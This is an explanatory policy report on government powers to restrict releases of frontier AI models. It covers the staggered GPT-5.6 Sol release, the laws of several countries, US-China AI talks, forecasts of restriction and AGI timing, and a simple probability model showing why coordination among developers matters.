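OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, without a formal order. On 26 June, it announced GPT-5.6 Sol but gave the model only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to AsiaOne. OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

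OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this process the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to get a wider release within weeks. The company had also just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

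The government's caution did not match OpenAI's assessment of the danger. OpenAI had found that Sol did not reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Eight weeks after Sol's public release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which did reach that threshold.

Quartz (2026) notes that a list of government-approved customers went beyond the review in Trump's order. Critics objected to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models. Without published criteria, a company can't know what would get its model approved, and officials can favour one company over another.

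### What the laws allow

Few governments have a clear legal power to stop a company from releasing a general AI system on the grounds that it is too capable. Several can demand information, and some can act after release.

| Measure | Can it stop a first release? | Can it withdraw a released model? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Yes, for foreign nationals, if courts accept it | Yes, with the same limits | A licence for each export |
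| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | None; developers may submit models for testing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | None in law; companies promise internal controls and outside audits |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | It requires no approval before release | Yes, within the EU | Measures to reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Published safety plans, model reports and incident reports |
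| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Similar disclosures to California's |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes, for many public services in mainland China | Yes, by suspending the service | Security assessment and registration |

The European Union has the clearest power to withdraw a model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requests by fining developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

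The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can make a developer's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. But a developer doesn't need permission to launch, so Europeans could be using an above-expert general system before the Commission acted. An order from the Commission also wouldn't stop sales of the system outside the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own plan. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also change its plan, so a promise to withhold dangerous models binds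 it only until it publishes a new version of the plan.

New York's lawmakers originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and moved closer to California's law.

The White House accord is weaker still. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor might warn a board against releasing a system, but the accord gives nobody legal power to stop the release.

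China's 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration before the release of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and regulators have applied them to most chatbots. Officials can delay a product or refuse to register it. They designed the rules mainly to control chatbot output, but they could also use them to keep a very capable system off the Chinese market. The rules cover services to the public in mainland China, so they are poorly suited to restricting model weights that a Chinese company publishes for people elsewhere. The export restrictions that Beijing proposed in late 2026 could cover some of those releases.

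Anthropic itself supports giving the US government the power it lacks. Shortly before the June order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law could stop a first release and would apply to Americans as well as foreigners, but Congress would have to pass it.

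### Models hosted abroad

Even under a clear national law, people could still look for an equivalent system in another country. The June order had this weakness. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreigner who could no longer use Fable 5 could use Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws.

Export controls fit open weights better than remote access, because anyone who downloads the weights receives the technology itself. The US government could probably require an American developer to get a licence before putting an above-expert system online. It would have a harder time once the weights were public because, as Harvard Law Review notes, US export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated.

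American export law gives the United States little power over a Chinese company that publishes its own model weights from China. New legislation could require American websites to remove the weights and bar American cloud companies from running them. But a foreign company could still run the system and sell access over the internet. To stop Americans from using that service, the United States would have to block websites and payments on a scale more typical of China.

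Strict controls can also drive customers to foreign alternatives. A hospital or bank outside the United States has good reason to avoid depending on a model that the US government can switch off within hours. If enough customers think this way, restricting American models will increase the revenue of the foreign developers that could undermine the restriction.

### What the United States and China have agreed

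Only a few countries have developers near the frontier, so an agreement between the United States and China could close many of these gaps. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the plan in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of their AI talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the AI dialogue. The accounts are otherwise almost identical. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither mentioned a limit on releasing models.

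On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. On the eve of the summit, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

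Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the alert channel would first require each government to have rules making its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

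If the channel works, it could help contain an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Shared testing methods might also make a later agreement on release easier, since each side would need a way to tell whether the other's models had exceeded a limit. But reporting incidents does not itself restrict what a country's companies can sell or publish.

### Whether governments would want to keep the public out

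The best argument for expecting state control is that governments have already acted fast when a model worried them. The United States took Fable 5 offline in an evening and got OpenAI to hold back Sol by asking. Officials would have more reason to intervene if a system outperformed nearly all experts, and a disaster involving a weaker model could persuade lawmakers to give them clearer powers.

Governments have equally strong reasons to want AI used. Trump's June order calls for deploying the best technology rapidly and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Rozenshtein thought one reason the government wanted to settle the Fable dispute quickly was that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails when he and Xi agreed on the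 alert channel, because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

Not all of these motives require public access. An army can use a system that is closed to civilians, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was about how freely the military could use Anthropic's models. Officials could also give hospitals and power companies gated access to a system, as they did with Mythos 5. If military advantage were the main concern, a government might prefer to keep an above-expert system from the public, since foreign developers could train their own models on the answers from a public service.

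Restricting access is harder when a government wants AI for economic use. Raising productivity requires millions of firms and workers to use AI, including small businesses that would struggle with a long approval process. The government could approve them in large numbers, but officials would have to examine each one or let the vetting become a formality. If a rival country allowed unrestricted use, companies would complain that the safety policy put them at a disadvantage to competitors there.

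A ban that kept a system from the public until the end of 2036 would also have to last through the rest of the Trump administration and the next two presidential terms. An export-control letter is poorly suited to this because a later commerce secretary can withdraw it. A law would last longer, but Congress could still weaken it if the public saw foreigners using better AI, or if newer systems made the restricted one seem ordinary.

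## What forecasters expect

Forecasters think a Western government will probably restrict at least one AI release on safety grounds before the end of 2036. They disagree much more about when a general system above human-expert level will exist. Restricting one release would do little to keep such a system from the public for years.

### One restricted release

The survey closest to the question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests.

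Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). After 2028, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly one in six each year that the first such restriction occurs, if none has happened yet. At that rate, the cumulative chance would pass 80% by the end of 2036.

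Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute did not count the order because its rule covers only directives that restrict a system's release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer case, because OpenAI delayed its public launch at the government's request. In *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, McNeal (2026) writes that Altman reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The review process was voluntary, although the quote sounds like it describes an order. The institute said it would monitor GPT-5.6 and related models, but its rule refers to a directive and OpenAI received a request, so Sol probably doesn't count.

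In a related Manifold market, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, people bet on whether a government will legally require either company to restrict a general-purpose model before 2027. If a company holds a model back because officials asked it to, that doesn't count, even if the company gives their findings as its reason. The price on 17 June 2026 implied a 40% chance, but hardly anyone had traded, and the bets are in play money.

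Panel members who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They considered the EU's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act the earliest plausible trigger for a restriction. That trigger may be weaker than they thought, because the European Commission would probably act only after a launch, as the US government did in June.

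Forecasters who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to act while companies hold back voluntarily. They also argued that governments usually regulate how a technology is used and seldom whether its makers may publish it. OpenAI's agreement to delay Sol supports the first argument, since officials got what they wanted without an order.

The panel's forecast covers something far weaker than keeping the public out. The answer could be "yes" if a government restricted one company's model for a few weeks while competitors sold similar ones. Keeping the public from using general systems above expert level would take restrictions that bind every developer able to build them, including those in China, for up to nine years. The question also misses some restrictions, so the answer could be "no" even if Anthropic chose to keep a system to itself until 2036 or Beijing banned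 a release.

### Forecasts of government power

Lasting restriction would be more likely if a government had a permanent legal power to block releases. In late 2025, forecasters thought the United States was unlikely to get this power soon. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, showed a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier AI before 2028, based on 72 forecasters (*Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment*, 2025). It also showed a 25% chance that federal rules would mandate safety checks before 20 January 2029.

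Metaculus forecasters gave a 60% chance that at least one developer would release a frontier model in 2029 without outside testing for dangerous capabilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). They doubted that every developer would meet even this requirement, which is much weaker than withholding a model.

These figures record opinion from before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and before the June order, so they are not current odds. Events since then offer mixed evidence. The US government showed that it could take a model off the market within hours, but it used a disputed export rule, and Congress has not given it a formal veto.

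In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also gave fairly low odds, 26%, of a new federal safety requirement for AI companies that year. Trump's order the following month did not impose one.

A government could also restrict access by taking control of the system. Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of at least one US AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025).

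*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. The workshop defined a government-led project as one in which the government decides when to start and stop training, and whether and how to use the finished model.

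The participants first studied 35 past American innovations. The government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies in that set and 78% of the megaprojects, but only 23% of the earlier advances in AI. Competition with China was a reason to expect a government project, but tight budgets, a preference for private enterprise and the speed of AI progress were reasons to doubt it.

The 34% is an average of widely differing views, few of which changed after discussion. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

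Participants saw a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it. Multiplying this by the chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance that the agencies with the most reason to keep it secret would run it. Even then, a contractor could keep its own copy of the model, and a private company might build the next one.

A disaster could make all these restrictions more likely. In the June survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035.

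The effect of such an event on public access would depend on its cause. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An attack by someone using a public chatbot would strengthen the case for keeping strong models from the public, while a faulty AI system at a power company would support regulating power companies more than restricting public access.

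### When there might be something to restrict

The same panel expects AGI much later than the first restricted release. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters put the 50% date at 2047.

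The median expert expects the first restricted release about twenty years before AGI. Panel members must therefore mostly be imagining restrictions on weaker systems, perhaps ones unusually good at hacking. This makes their forecast poor evidence about what governments would do with a general system above human-expert level.

Combining the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%) and a lower chance by the end of 2036. If these estimates are right, the public most likely won't have such a system by then because nobody will be selling one.

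However, the panel's date could fall well after the first such system exists, because the institute's definition excludes systems that are withheld or too expensive to run. Most of the panel would also have to agree that the system met the standard, which could take time after it went on sale.

Other forecasts use different definitions and give very different dates.

| Who made the forecast | What the system must do | When they expect it | What this leaves of the period to the end of 2036 |
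|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Central date 2050, if before 2100 | Nothing at the central date |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Central date 2047, if before 2100 | Nothing at the central date |
| Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Half expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040 | Six years or more, if the first half are right |
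| Superforecasters, 2022 | Meet Metaculus's definition of AGI | 25% chance by 2048 | Probably nothing |

The AI Digest respondents gave the earliest dates, even though their definition seems to include physical work. They were not a neutral sample, because The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, recruited most of the 421 through its newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, since most of those with professional or academic experience in AI had five years or less.

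The 2022 forecast has the opposite weakness, because the 33 superforecasters made it before ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also criticises the definition of AGI they used. It requires robotics, so AI that can do most office work may still not meet it, but it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change, uses a definition closer to an above-expert general system. It asks when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. This definition doesn't require robotics, but it would exclude a system that outperformed every expert if that system were slower or more expensive than people.

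### How earlier forecasts of AI fared

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do, although some short-term predictions have been very accurate. In a survey, AI Digest asked people to predict results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened.

| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
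| Very difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

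The errors on hacking, revenue and public concern all affect whether models can be kept from public use. Better hacking ability strengthens the case for withholding models, but higher revenue makes withholding them more expensive. Low public concern puts less pressure on politicians to require it. The respondents were more worried about AI than most people, but they still underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

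The forecasters also misjudged danger in biology. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could design a new threat, but a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had started from that figure and assumed revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

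The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have underestimated AI scores on several tests. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had few problems, so the jump was smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them.

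Progress on longer tasks also came sooner than the panel expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. The figure was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

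The median expert didn't expect the figure to reach eight hours until 2030. If it doubled only once a year from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

Mathematics has moved even faster. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. The seven problems each carry a $1 million prize and include the Riemann hypothesis. About a year after that forecast, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. The median expert had left a 40% chance that this would not happen even by 2040, though an early success doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong.

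This record is a good reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because much professional work lacks the clear answers and quick feedback of test problems. Also, people in the AI Digest survey who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. A general system above human-expert level could plausibly arrive in the early 2030s, and someone would then have to keep it from the public for several years.

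### Why coordination matters more than resolve

The hardest part to forecast is how long the public would have to wait after such a system first exists. *Long list of AI questions* includes a version of this question, on how much time will pass between the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour and an equally capable program that anyone can download free. It carries the label "UF", which Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, applies to questions that may be too difficult to resolve. To resolve this one, somebody would have to know what companies had built in private and judge whether a public model was equally capable.

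The wait for public release depends on how many developers have an above-expert general system and how likely each is to hold it back. Suppose five developers have one, which is realistic because *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Suppose also that each has a 90% chance of holding its system back in any given year, a figure assumed here to represent developers strongly inclined to do so.

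If the developers decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back for four years is

0.9^(5 × 4) = 0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

There are twenty separate decisions, and the public gets access if even one goes the other way. If the developers always move together, there is only one shared decision a year:

0.9^4 ≈ 66%.

Each developer is equally likely to withhold its system in both cases. But independent developers release theirs at different times, and the first release ends the restriction for everyone.

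| Years of restriction | Five independent developers | Two groups, each moving together | All five moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| 2 | 35% | 66% | 81% |
| 4 | 12% | 43% | 66% |
| 6 | 4% | 28% | 53% |
| 9 | 1% | 15% | 39% |

The column with two groups could represent American developers under one rule and Chinese developers under another, with no agreement between their governments. National rules would help a great deal, but the restriction would still be more likely than not to fail within four years.

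If one developer were certain never to release its system and the other four each kept an independent 90% chance of holding back each year, the chance that all five hold back for four years would rise only from 12% to 19%. If all five had a 95% yearly chance, it would reach 36%. To match the 66% that coordination achieves, each developer acting independently would need a yearly chance of about 98%.

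Even a fairly unreliable agreement improves the odds, as long as its chance of surviving each year is above 59%, the one-year figure for five independent developers. With a 70% chance of surviving each year, it would last four years about 24% of the time, which is poor but still twice the figure for relying on each company separately.

The independent case may be too pessimistic about the first few years, because developers are unlikely to reach expert level all at once. If one developer had such a system in the first year and another joined it each year after that, four years would involve ten decisions instead of twenty, and the chance of success would be 35%. The slower start would help much less over nine years, which would involve 35 decisions and a chance of success below 3%.

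New developers also weaken an agreement. Each one that stays outside it, with the same 90% annual chance of holding back, cuts the chance of a four-year restriction by about a third. If all five original developers act together and one newcomer acts alone, the chance falls from 66% to 43%. Theft and leaks would lower it further.

A law can make developers act together only if it controls the decision to release. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a framework that would require government testing before release but would not let the testers block a model. Developers could also release a model if the testers missed a deadline. All five companies would follow the same procedure, but each would still decide for itself whether to sell.
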